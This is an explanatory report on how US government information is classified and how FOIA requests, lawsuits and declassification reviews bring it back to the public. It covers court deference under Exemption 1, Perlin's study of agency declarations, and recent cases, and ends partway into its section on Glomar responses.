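# Freedom of Information Exemptions and Declassification as Channels of Public Oversight

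## How government information becomes secret and which routes lead back to the public

Governments keep some of their information from the public because its release could help an enemy, expose an informant or damage relations with an ally. The United States does this mainly by classifying information. An authorised official marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and then only people with a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know it for their work may see it. But the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency withholds them. The classification rules also provide for reviews, expiry dates and some published statistics.

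Presidents have written most of the classification rules by executive order, from Harry Truman's in 1951 to Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both kept Obama's order, according to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA. A president can change these rules without a vote in Congress, and an outsider who thinks an official has broken them has almost no way to go to court except through FOIA.

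### Who may classify, and what

The three levels differ in how much harm the official expects from a leak. A leak of Confidential information could be expected to cause "damage" to national security, of Secret information "serious damage", and of Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". At every level the official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

Section 1.1 of the White House order sets four conditions for classifying information. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall within a listed subject category. The official must also judge that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The second condition matters for technology because a private company's own research stays outside this system until the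 government pays for it or otherwise gains control of it. Officials are supposed to leave information unclassified when there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, but the same section gives outsiders no right to enforce this in court.

Section 1.4 lists eight subject categories:

- (a) military plans, weapons systems or operations
- (b) information from foreign governments
- (c) intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology
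- (d) foreign relations and activities, including confidential sources
- (e) scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- (f) programs for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities
- (g) vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructure, projects or plans relating to national security
- (h) weapons of mass destruction

Information only has to "pertain to" one of these categories. A federal appeals court in Washington observed that "pertains" is "not a very demanding verb", a remark the Department of Justice quotes in its guide. An AI system with military or hacking uses could plausibly come under (a), (e) or (g). Because the categories exclude very little, most of the restraint on classification has to come from the judgment about damage.

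Original classification is the first decision to make a piece of information secret. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials whom the president designates may make this decision, as may anyone to whom they delegate the power in writing. Nineteen agencies reported only 1,661 such delegations in the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system. ISOO's inspectors still thought the number was too high. At one agency, they found four people with the power to classify who had not made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years.

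Nearly all classification marking is derivative. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarises classified information must carry its marking into the new document, and needs no classifying authority of their own to do so. If an analyst writes a ten-page memo that includes one paragraph from a Secret cable, both that paragraph and the memo as a whole are Secret, although the analyst is supposed to mark which portions are unclassified. Staff also classify derivatively by looking up a topic in a classification guide, a manual of an agency's earlier classification decisions. If the sources have different declassification dates, the new document takes the latest.

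A vague entry in a classification guide can spread through thousands of documents. In fiscal year 2024 ISOO examined nine guides and found eight of them deficient. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the reader. ISOO also checked 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common problem was a missing list of sources, so the figure is evidence of sloppy paperwork more than of needless secrecy. But without that list, a later reviewer will struggle to work out why a document is secret.

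Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something that meets the test for secrecy. They may also classify a record after someone has requested it, if they decide document by document and the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official takes part in or directs the work.

### The ban on hiding mistakes

Section 1.7 of the White House order forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. It also forbids them to classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security.

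The phrase "in order to" weakens the ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment, because it makes the ban depend on the classifier's motive. A report on a failed weapons test can lawfully stay secret if it describes a real vulnerability, even if it also embarrasses the officials who ran the test. An outsider who suspects a cover-up would have to prove what an official intended, usually without having seen the document.

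Insiders are better placed because people with authorised access may formally challenge a classification, and the order encourages them to. Few people in the intelligence agencies use this procedure. The Information Security Oversight Office's (ISOO) *2017 Report to the President* recorded 721 formal challenges that year. The Defense Department accounted for 677 of them, and the six largest intelligence agencies combined accounted for three. Reviewers upheld the original decision in 88% of cases and overturned it, wholly or partly, in 8%. ISOO's director may also order an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the rules, though the agency can appeal to the president.

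### Restricted Data, special access programs and controlled unclassified information

Congress set the rules for Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever came up with it, without any official deciding to classify it. It stays secret until the government removes it from the category, and the ordinary rule that old records lose their classification after 25 years does not apply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, calls Restricted Data the most notable exception to a system that otherwise runs almost entirely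 on executive orders.

A special access program further restricts information that is already classified. Even people with a Top Secret clearance need specific approval to see it. Under section 4.3 of the White House order, only six officials or their principal deputies may create such a program without special permission from the president: the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the heads of the State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that normal access rules would not protect it. Agency heads review each program every year. For the most sensitive programs, they may limit access by ISOO, the watchdog office, to its director alone. It is hard for the public to request records of a program that nobody outside has heard of.

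Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, such as personal data, law enforcement files and companies' proprietary information. A 2010 executive order was meant to replace the labels agencies had invented for such information with one system. Agencies had until the end of 2020 to issue their policies, but only half had finished by the end of fiscal year 2024, according to ISOO, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish in December 2029. To refuse a FOIA request for information labeled CUI, an agency must still find an exemption that applies.

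### How a FOIA request works

Any person, including a foreigner or a company, may file a FOIA request without giving a reason, though intelligence agencies may refuse requests from foreign governments. FOIA covers executive agencies but not Congress, the courts or the president's closest advisers. The requester must describe the records well enough for staff to find them. The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply, plus ten more in unusual circumstances, such as a large or scattered set of files. If a record contains another agency's classified information, the first agency must refer it to that agency for review, which lengthens the wait.

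The agency may withhold only what falls under one of nine exemptions:

1. properly classified information
2. internal personnel rules and practices
3. information that another statute protects
4. trade secrets and confidential commercial information
5. privileged internal communications, including drafts, advice and lawyers' work
6. files whose release would invade personal privacy
7. law enforcement records whose release would cause certain listed harms
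8. reports on the supervision of banks
9. geological data about wells

When part of a record is exempt, officials must still release any other part they can reasonably separate from it, which is why released documents often have passages blacked out.

Exemption 1 ties the statute to the president's order on classification. It protects records that an executive order authorises officials to keep secret and that are "in fact properly classified" under that order. The Department of Justice explains that someone with the authority must have actually classified the record, following the procedure, and that it is not enough that the agency could have done so. But the order allows classification after a request has come in, so an agency that notices in time that a record was not properly classified can often still classify it.

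A requester who gets a refusal has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, and the agency has 20 working days to answer. The next step is a lawsuit in federal district court. If the agency misses its deadline for answering the original request, the requester can skip the appeal and sue. Many do, because the judge can then set a schedule for working through the pages. The rules formally favor the requester, since the judge considers the matter afresh and the agency must justify each refusal. In classified cases, however, judges give heavy weight to sworn statements from the agency's officials.

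In such a lawsuit, only the government has read the documents. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, faced this problem when he sought the Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had to supply an itemised list tying each withheld passage to an exemption and a reason, rather than simply assert that a mass of paper was exempt. An entry in this list, now called a Vaughn index, might give a memo's date, its length, the offices that sent and received it, a general description such as "assessment of a system's vulnerabilities", the exemption and the expected harm. Even when the lawsuit fails, the index may show outsiders that a review took place, when, and between which offices. If the description would itself reveal a secret, the agency can include very little detail or explain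 itself to the judge in private.

### How big the system is

Nobody knows with any precision how much information the government classifies. The last government-wide counts are in ISOO's report for 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and about 49 million derivative ones, which copy or draw on information already classified. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. Classification cost the government an estimated $18.39 billion that year, and private contractors spent another $1.49 billion.

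The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) then stopped publishing the counts. Its director, Mark Bradley, wrote in the office's *2018 Report to the President* that, after analysing agencies' submissions, he had concluded that ISOO needed new ways of collecting data that would be uniform, accurate and consistent with how agencies work with digital records. He expected the change to take several years. The Knight First Amendment Institute found in 2026 that ISOO had never resumed publishing government-wide counts.

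Bradley had a point about the data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Instead of Ramping Up, Declassification Activity Slowed in 2011* examined an earlier total of 127,072 original decisions. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had each reported four, while the State Department had reported 48,968. Agencies were plainly counting different things, so the total was precise but had little meaning. This also makes the trend hard to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that the number of new secrets fell to a record low of 39,240 in 2016, but warned against reading too much into it. The number rose 49% the next year. The derivative figure is less reliable still, because it is an estimate that ISOO could not verify. At one agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, ISOO's inspectors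 later found that most were replies to emails or forwarded copies.

Still, the dropped numbers were useful, because even an inaccurate series can show a sudden jump if agencies make the same mistakes every year. There has been no series since 2017. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), from the blog of a research group that specialises in declassified records, noted that the report had shrunk from 69 pages to 12. It no longer included the total cost, the number of pages reviewed for declassification or the number of review requests from the public.

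The surviving figures are patchy. Agencies told ISOO that they spent $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal year 2021, about $714 million in 2022, $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether the swings in the earlier years reflected real spending or changes in bookkeeping. Staff numbers look more reliable. The equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees worked mainly on declassification in 2024, including 539 on FOIA requests. That is a very small workforce for an estimated tens of millions of derivative classification decisions a year, even if the estimate is far off.

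### Overclassification and the case for secrecy

The best-known diagnosis of the system came in 1997 from the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress had set up in the mid-1990s under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* described secrecy as a form of government regulation, except that the public cannot know how much of it there is or what it covers. Too much secrecy leaves policymakers poorly informed, officials unaccountable and public debate short of facts. In practice, the commissioners said, secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret," a line quoted in Government Executive's *Panel* (1997).

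They also argued that excess secrecy was bad for security. Leaks had become almost routine, and people inside the government no longer trusted classification markings. With fewer secrets, officials could guard the remaining ones better. The commission wanted Congress to set the rules for classification in law. Under its plan, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press summarised it, secrecy would lapse after ten years unless an agency recertified the need, and after 30 years unless the agency could show that release would cause demonstrable harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy* covers the background to the Government Secrecy Act, a bill that members of the commission introduced but that never became law. The 2009 order adopted one proposal in weaker form by creating a National Declassification Center, which coordinates reviews but cannot release another agency's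 secrets over that agency's objection.

The commission accepted part of the security case for broad secrecy, writing that some secrecy is vital to save lives and conduct diplomacy. According to court decisions collected in the Department of Justice's guide, informants stop talking if they doubt that their names will stay hidden, and in some countries exposure can mean prison or death. Small facts can matter too. In 2017 a federal judge let the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) withhold the vendor and price of a phone hacking tool because releasing them could make it harder to get into terrorists' phones in future. Another judge accepted the same year that printouts from a legal database could, taken together, reveal something that no single page did. In 1993 an appeals court upheld secrecy even for code-related information dating back to 1934. All of these decisions reflect the fact that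 an agency can later release a record it wrongly withheld but can never take back one it wrongly released.

That asymmetry is real, but it leaves out the harm caused by waiting. If the record concerns a decision that voters or legislators could still have changed, releasing it after the decision takes effect does not make up for the delay. The argument about small facts also has no clear limit, since almost any fact might let someone work out a secret. It justifies withholding an informant's name much better than it justifies the sheer volume of classified information, which Bradley himself told the president in the 2017 ISOO report was hindering the sharing of information needed to respond to threats.

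### The channels side by side

Besides filing a FOIA request, a person can ask for a mandatory declassification review, in which the agency re-examines a specific classified record, and can appeal a refusal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Historically valuable records are supposed to lose their classification automatically after 25 years, and officials can release information whenever they choose. The public has no right to challenge any of these decisions in court, but someone who loses before the panel can still file a FOIA request for the same record and sue over that request. The delays below include both legal deadlines and actual waits, which are usually much longer than the deadlines.

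| Channel | Who decides | Can a court review it? | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA request and appeal | The agency, and any other agency whose information is in the record | Yes | 20 working days per step by law; often months or years for classified records |
| FOIA lawsuit | A federal district judge | Yes, a higher court | Commonly one to several years |
| Mandatory declassification review | The agency that classified the record | No | After a year without an answer, the requester may go to ISCAP |
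| ISCAP appeal | Officials from six departments and offices | No | About a decade for some appeals decided in fiscal year 2024 |
| Automatic declassification | Nobody, unless an agency obtains an exemption | No | 25 years; 50 or more for exempt records |
| Release by executive decision | The president, an agency head or another authorised official | No | No schedule |
| ISOO's annual statistics | ISOO, using agencies' own figures | No | About ten months after the end of fiscal year 2024 |

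## How courts review the national security exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act

A FOIA lawsuit is the only way for a member of the public to ask someone outside the executive branch to order the release of a classified record. Judges have clearly had this power since 1974, but they seldom use it. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) cites a count by legal scholars Susan Nevelow Mart and Tom Ginsburg of 163 rulings on Exemption 1, the national security exemption, by the federal trial court in Washington between 1974 and 2012. Requesters won at least part of their case in six of them, or 3.7%. Congress had told judges to look at each refusal afresh, but in practice they mostly ask whether the agency's explanation is believable.

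### EPA v. Mink and the 1974 amendments

When Congress passed FOIA in 1966, it told judges to decide disputes *de novo* (afresh), without presuming that the agency was right. This deliberately broke with ordinary administrative law, under which judges largely defer to an agency's findings. But judges soon made an exception for military and diplomatic secrets. In *Epstein v. Resor* (1969), a historian wanted an Army file on Operation Keelhaul, the forced return of displaced Soviet citizens. A federal court in California would overturn the Army's decision only if it was "clearly arbitrary and unsupportable", and the court of appeals agreed.

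In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), Representative Patsy Mink and other members of Congress sought a report about nuclear weapons testing in Alaska. The Supreme Court ruled that, to withhold a record under Exemption 1, an agency had only to swear that someone had classified it under the president's order. Judges could not read the record or question whether the classification made sense. The justices reasoned that Exemption 1 relied on the president's order to define what was secret, so Congress had chosen to accept the executive branch's decisions.

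Congress overruled the decision the next year. Amid the Watergate scandal it amended FOIA, President Gerald Ford vetoed the bill, and both houses overrode him. The amendments made four changes that still govern lawsuits over classified records:

- Judges decide afresh whether an agency may withhold a record, even a classified one.
- Judges may read the disputed records in private, which lawyers call in camera review.
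- Exemption 1 covers a record only if officials followed both the procedures and the substantive criteria in the president's order.
- Agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

Ford had wanted much weaker review. He asked the committee reconciling the House and Senate bills for an express presumption that every classification was proper, which a judge could reject only if the decision was arbitrary and capricious. The committee refused, and wrote in its report that the burden of proof remained on the government. But it also wrote that it expected judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement about a record's classified status, because defense and foreign policy officials have "unique insights" into the harm that disclosure might do.

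Some scholars whom Perlin cites think the committee wrote this sentence to head off the veto, which came anyway. The sentence never became part of the statute, but judges have relied on it ever since. They could as easily have relied on the Senate's own report, which urged them to look beyond a "Secret" stamp to the "inherent justification" for the stamp.

### What an agency has to show

Judges decide nearly all FOIA cases on summary judgment, meaning from the written submissions, without a trial. The agency files sworn declarations from its officials, usually with a Vaughn index, and the requester rarely gets to question the people who signed them. To withhold a record under Exemption 1, the agency must meet five requirements:

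1. An official with the necessary authority has classified the information under the president's order.
2. The information pertains to one of the order's eight subject categories.
3. Disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the agency can describe the damage.
4. The agency has released whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret parts.
5. The agency reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or another law forbids the disclosure.

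Most cases depend on the third requirement. The agency must give a reasonably specific account of the harm disclosure could cause, but it does not have to prove that harm would follow. The Department of Justice notes in its FOIA guide that judges expect any account of future harm to be partly speculative and regard a demand for proof of actual harm as "overstepping". The account can still fail if other evidence contradicts it or if the agency has acted in bad faith.

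Congress added the fifth requirement, the foreseeable-harm rule, in the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016. The rule matters more for internal drafts and advice, which an agency could otherwise withhold without explaining what harm disclosure would cause. It adds little for classified records, because an official must already expect disclosure to cause damage before classifying anything. In 2021, a federal judge in Washington ruled that the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction had satisfied the 2016 rule with the same submissions that supported its Exemption 1 claims.

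The fourth requirement, segregability, is more useful to requesters because a judge can enforce it without questioning anyone's prediction of harm. Blutstein's *Court opinion issued Dec. 31, 2025* describes a case about State Department records on the 1979 killing of the US ambassador to Afghanistan. The judge upheld most of the redactions but found that the department still had to clarify whether it had withheld unclassified material under Exemption 1. The judge also found the search inadequate because the department had looked in only one bureau.

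A judge who reviews records one by one can uphold some withholdings and reject others. In *Rosenberg v. DOD* (2018), the judge allowed the Defense Department to withhold information about detainees' conduct, health and transfers to other countries, but not individual detainees' reactions to news of their transfers. The judge did not accept that officials had properly classified those reactions.

### How fresh review became deference

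The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears many FOIA appeals and has written most of the leading opinions. In *Ray v. Turner* (1978), it confirmed that judges could choose to read classified records, but told them to start with the agency's sworn statement, give it substantial weight, and read the records only if they were still uncertain. So the statement the requester is challenging also largely determines whether the judge checks it against the records.

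Later rulings made courts less likely to check an agency's classification decisions. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit told judges not to inquire in detail into whether they agreed with an agency's opinion. In *Wolf v. CIA* (2007), it held that an agency's justification is sufficient if it appears "logical" or "plausible". In *Schaerr v. Department of Justice* (2023), it warned judges not to "micromanage" decisions about secrecy and asked only whether the agency had "plausibly asserted" that it had properly classified the information.

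An agency might refuse to release the date of a meeting because an adversary could use it to work out how fast a weapons program is moving. A judge reviewing the claim afresh would ask how much the date adds to what is already public and how likely it is that anyone could draw that conclusion. Under the plausibility standard, the judge need only find that the agency's reasoning makes sense. Many claims of harm meet that standard even though the harm is unlikely.

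The mosaic argument is that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. It makes a secrecy claim even harder for a judge to reject, because the judge does not have the other facts. Perlin notes that the government used to support the argument by citing wording in an earlier executive order. Obama's order dropped that wording, but judges still accept the argument.

Courts sometimes reject stock phrases. The Ninth Circuit rejected the FBI's explanations as "boilerplate" in *Wiener v. FBI* (1991). In *Campbell v. DOJ* (1998), the D.C. Circuit found that the FBI had not connected the documents to the standards for secrecy, and sent the case back. But a judge who finds an explanation inadequate will usually ask for a better one before ordering the agency to release anything.

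### Perlin's study of the sworn statements

Perlin examined whether the quality of an agency's explanation affects who wins. The study covers federal rulings on Exemption 1 issued after Obama's classification order of December 2009. Perlin reviewed every case a search found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it, for a total of 106 entries. A lawsuit could supply several entries if it produced more than one decision or involved more than one agency.

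Perlin scored each set of declarations from 0 to 3, taking the Vaughn index into account where possible. Declarations scored low if they merely asserted that a record contained intelligence sources and methods, and high if they named a concrete harm and explained how releasing the record would cause it. Perlin gives the example of a document about handing a captured fighter to an unnamed ally. Disclosing the document could endanger the prisoner, disrupt the logistics of the transfer and damage relations with the ally.

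Perlin scored the declarations without looking at the outcome, and chose the higher score when in doubt. Ten Yale students who did not know what the project was about then scored a random set of the declarations, and their average for each one matched Perlin's score.

| Quality of the declaration | Rulings | Government won | Judge asked for more or put off a decision | Government lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
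| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76.2%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69.2%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85.4%) | 4 | 2 |

The government won 84 of the 106 rulings and lost five. Perlin ran two statistical models, one using quality alone and one that also accounted for the classification level, whether the judge had read the records, whether the agency had filed a secret declaration, and which party's presidents had appointed the judges. Quality made no statistically significant difference to the outcome in either model. Perlin concluded that most courts "simply rubberstamp" the government's claims.

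That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data support. With only 21 clearly inadequate declarations, the true rate at which judges accept them could be anywhere from a little over half to about nine in ten. Agencies with the best declarations won nine percentage points more often than those with the worst, and a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance in so small a sample.

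The first row of the table is more troubling than the models because it shows that judges accepted 16 explanations that, by Perlin's scoring, fell short of the courts' own lenient standard. The last row is more favorable to the agencies. Perlin scored 39% of the declarations as clearly adequate, and acknowledges that this conflicts with the common complaint that agencies file mostly boilerplate.

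The government may win so often because it gives up its weak cases early. Perlin estimates that the National Security Agency (NSA) fully or partly withdrew only about 0.2% of its Exemption 1 claims after internal appeals, and the CIA 0.7%, but these figures are low partly because few requesters appeal. Nobody has figures for what agencies release after a lawsuit begins, and Perlin left out cases in which the government voluntarily released more records. The study therefore measures how judges rule, and a requester may gain a lot from a lawsuit without winning a ruling.

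The government also wins most FOIA cases that don't involve classified information. Paul Verkuil, a scholar of administrative law, found that judges sided with agencies in 89% of FOIA cases after he excluded those about Exemption 1.

### Recent rulings

The government may not classify information to hide mistakes, and Nick Turse, an investigative journalist, tried to use that ban to get records about a US drone strike. The strike, near El Buur in Somalia on April 1, 2018, killed a woman and her four-year-old daughter. In March 2019, Turse asked Special Operations Command for its review of the strike. The command found three records. It withheld one in full and released the other two, a single slide and a 117-page investigation report, with redactions. The Pentagon separately released part of a six-page exhibit to the report.

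Turse argued that officials had classified the rest to conceal errors or violations of law. He cited news articles and public statements indicating that the victims were easy to tell apart from an adult man, and that a second strike killed them as they ran from a truck. According to the same material, the drone operators were inexperienced and under time pressure, and the military did not acknowledge the deaths for a year.

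In *Turse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Turse, who had requested military records. Judge Amit Mehta wrote that a requester needs evidence that contradicts the classification or shows bad faith, and called this "a tough hill to climb". The military's declarations described the redacted material as tactics, missions, rules of engagement and intelligence methods, and explained how an enemy could use it. Mehta accepted these explanations and declined to read the records himself. He also took the military's release of pages that Turse used extensively in an article as a sign of good faith.

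This reasoning disadvantages the requester, because what the agency released counts in its favor and the requester cannot use what it withheld as evidence against it. In fairness to the judge, a description of special forces tactics could be properly secret whatever else officials hoped to hide, and the request did produce enough information for Turse to report on what went wrong. But if these facts were not enough to get the judge to read the file, an outsider will rarely be able to prove an improper motive. The ruling came nearly six years after the request.

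The Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, an advocacy group, asked six agencies whether they had intercepted the communications of 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees, or revealed those members' names in intelligence reports. The agencies refused to confirm or deny that they had such records. The group argued on procedural grounds that the agencies could not rely on Exemption 1, because they had not set a declassification date or made the markings that the president's order requires "at the time of original classification".

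The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ* (2025), where Judge Patricia Millett found the agencies' predictions of harm sufficient. She also reasoned that the duties to set a declassification date and mark a document arise only after an official has made a valid decision to classify, so neglecting them does not undo that decision. In this case, the secret was whether the records existed, so there was also no document to mark.

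Notice & Comment's *FOIA and Classification Procedures* (2025), a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, called it sensible to protect information when the missing steps are not central to the decision. But it pointed out that dates and stated reasons prompt officials to declassify information on time. They also help a judge decide, years later, whether the reasons for secrecy still hold. Congress made compliance with the order's procedures a condition of the exemption in 1974, but after this ruling the condition covers only some of them.

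An agency can raise national security even after it has lost a case, as The New York Times learned. In September 2024, the newspaper asked the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency for a list of Elon Musk's security clearances. The agency withheld both pages it had, citing only Musk's privacy. Musk had told a town hall that he had a top-secret clearance, and later wrote that he also had clearances "that themselves are classified", according to the opinion in FindLaw's *New York Times Company v. United States Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency*. In October 2025, Judge Denise Cote ordered the agency to release the list. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, she found at least two significant public interests in disclosure: whether the head of a company that handles sensitive government work held the right clearances, and how well the agency did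 its vetting.

The government then raised a national security argument. According to the Department of Justice, Cote wrote in March 2026 that the government was taking "a second bite at the summary judgment apple" on grounds it should have raised earlier. She allowed the argument anyway, citing her appeals court's practice of deferring to predictions of harm, and let the government black out two entries it had identified in a private submission. The newspaper could not see that submission, so it could not properly respond.

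Courts do not always give agencies this latitude. In the same month, a federal judge in Washington refused to consider a claim of lawyers' privilege that the Department of Veterans Affairs had raised too late, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a running digest of FOIA decisions. Cote's leniency is easy to justify, since the lawyers made the mistake and other people might be harmed by it. But it gives agencies less reason to make their whole case at the start.

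In *Husch Blackwell v. Department of Commerce*, the judge demanded a better explanation. The law firm Husch Blackwell represents Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese chipmaker that the United States had placed on its Entity List of companies subject to export restrictions. According to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), the firm requested the final proposals behind that decision in September 2023 and sued a year later. The Commerce Department found 553 pages and at first withheld all of them. It later released ten pages in full and 124 in part, and then seven more.

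In October 2025 Judge John Bates ruled that the department had not adequately justified withholding the records. WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents in FOIA* (2025) reported that the department had told him the information was top secret and that its release would cause "grave damage", but had not explained why. Bates declined to read the records at that stage and let the department try again. In its new submissions, the department explained that disclosure would reveal intelligence targets and collection capabilities, along with the methods and priorities of export enforcement. In April 2026, according to FOIA Advisor, Bates ruled for the government. The firm had obtained a fuller explanation for the withholding, but no order to release the documents.

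### When officials have already made the information public

Requesters have a better chance if the government has already officially disclosed the information, because the official-acknowledgment rule then bars an agency from claiming an exemption for it. Courts usually apply a three-part test. The requested information must be as specific as the information released earlier, it must match that information, and the earlier release must have been official and documented. A leak does not meet this test, even if newspapers publish it widely.

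The best-known success is *New York Times Co. v. Department of Justice* (2014). Reporters and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted the government's legal reasoning for killing US citizens with drones, in particular Anwar al-Awlaki, a cleric killed in Yemen in 2011. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had set out that reasoning for the Defense Department in a secret 2010 memo. A trial judge ruled for the government in January 2013. Weeks later, someone leaked a 16-page Justice Department "white paper" on the same legal question. Steptoe's *Second Circuit Orders Release of Memo Discussing Legality of Drone Strikes* recounts that the appeals court took the white paper into account, although it was not part of the original case.

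Senior officials had also publicly assured Americans that the killings were lawful and that the office's advice set the boundaries. The appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, held that these assurances, together with a detailed analysis the government had made public, waived secrecy for the memo's legal reasoning, according to *New York Times v. DOJ*, a page by the privacy group EPIC. The judges wrote that it was no longer "logical" or "plausible" to claim that releasing the reasoning would do harm. That standard usually favors agencies, but the government failed to meet it here because the judges could compare its claim with what its own officials had said.

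According to the Department of Justice's summary, the appeals court agreed that officials had properly classified the memo and found that the waiver did not cover operational details. In its opinion, the Second Circuit ordered the release of redacted versions of the memo and a classified Vaughn index. The 41-page memo came out in June 2014. The next year, the same court let the government withhold nearly all the other legal opinions in dispute, according to Justia's *The New York Times Co. v. US DOJ* (2015). In December 2016, it ruled that the government did not have to release anything more, which the ACLU says ended more than five years of litigation.

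The rule helps the public most when officials want credit for a decision and talk about it in detail. If they say nothing, a requester has no official statement to rely on. The rule may even lead agencies to say less, since requesters can use any specific statement to argue for releasing the document behind it.

### Should judges defer?

The most practical argument for deference is that intelligence officers know which facts a foreign service already has and which ones it is missing, and judges do not. In a 2002 case about closed immigration hearings, a federal appeals court said that judges should not decide whether an isolated fact is sensitive, because they have little expertise in national security and cannot see how the fact fits with other information. There is also a constitutional argument. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that the president's authority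 over classified information comes mainly from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

A judge who is unsure also has reason to defer to the agency, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken withholding, cannot be undone.

Critics reply that the agencies are hardly neutral experts. Their officials work under pressure to prevent harm, and Perlin argues that this makes them overcautious about disclosure even when they act in good faith. If an official has already leaned toward secrecy because a leak would do more harm than a needless redaction, a judge who leans the same way for the same reason counts that difference in harm twice.

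The constitutional argument against judicial review of classification is weaker than it looks. Congress has asked judges only to check whether officials followed the president's secrecy rules, not to write their own, and this is ordinary work for a court. Perlin adds that presidential power is at its lowest when Congress has legislated against the president's wishes, as it did in 1974 when it amended the Act over Ford's veto.

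The critics' best evidence comes from a case in which someone outside the agency examined withheld records. The Washington Post sued for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, and the case grew to cover 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages. The court took the unusual step of appointing a special master, an outside expert who works for the judge. Seven years into the lawsuit, the special master reviewed a sample and questioned several of the redactions. The Defense Department then looked again and released numerous documents, one of which was the text of an Associated Press news report. Neither the department's declarations nor its Vaughn index had revealed what that document was. A judge who relied on the declarations alone could not have caught this mistake, though a single striking case does not show how often agencies make such mistakes.

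Some reformers want Congress to require judges to read the disputed records. Mart and Ginsburg found that appeals courts ordered disclosure more often when judges had read them. But Perlin notes that judges tend to read the records only when the government's case already looks weak, so the reading itself may not have changed the result. The files can also run to hundreds of pages, and a judge who read them would still lack the agency's context. A special court or more special masters would add expertise but would be expensive.

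Perlin proposes a less demanding reform: requiring agencies to state the probability that disclosure would harm national security. The three classification levels reflect only how bad the damage would be. Information can therefore be classified Top Secret because of a disaster that is very unlikely to happen, and the judge is not told the odds. An agency could give a range, such as 1% to 5%, and submit it privately if the number was sensitive. No probability would make secrecy automatic. Judges would have one more fact to weigh, and officials would have to consider likelihood before they signed.

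This might not change many rulings. Perlin expects honest estimates to be very low, often close to zero, but offers no record of past releases and their consequences to support this. A judge would also lack such a record, and so could not easily tell whether an estimate of 5% was careful. Perlin also cites research suggesting that people can still fear a terrible event after learning that it is improbable. The estimates would be more useful if an inspector general later compared them with what happened after similar records were released, because requesters could then show a court which agencies habitually exaggerated.

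## Refusals to confirm or deny, and the exemptions used alongside classification

Agencies seldom rely on classification alone, so information would often stay secret even if judges demanded better evidence of harm. In the lawsuit over surveillance of the congressional intelligence committees, five of the six agencies also cited Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects. The Justice Department and the FBI added grounds of their own. Millett upheld the refusals under Exemption 1, so she did not have to consider the other grounds. If she had rejected the Exemption 1 claims, the requester would still have had to defeat the others.

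### The Glomar response

An agency gives a Glomar response when it refuses to say whether it has any records matching a request. The name comes from the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to lift a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. The cover story was that the billionaire Howard Hughes wanted to mine the seabed. When reporters found out about the operation, the CIA tried to talk several news organisations out of reporting it. A journalist, Harriet Phillippi, requested the agency's records of those attempts, and the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any.

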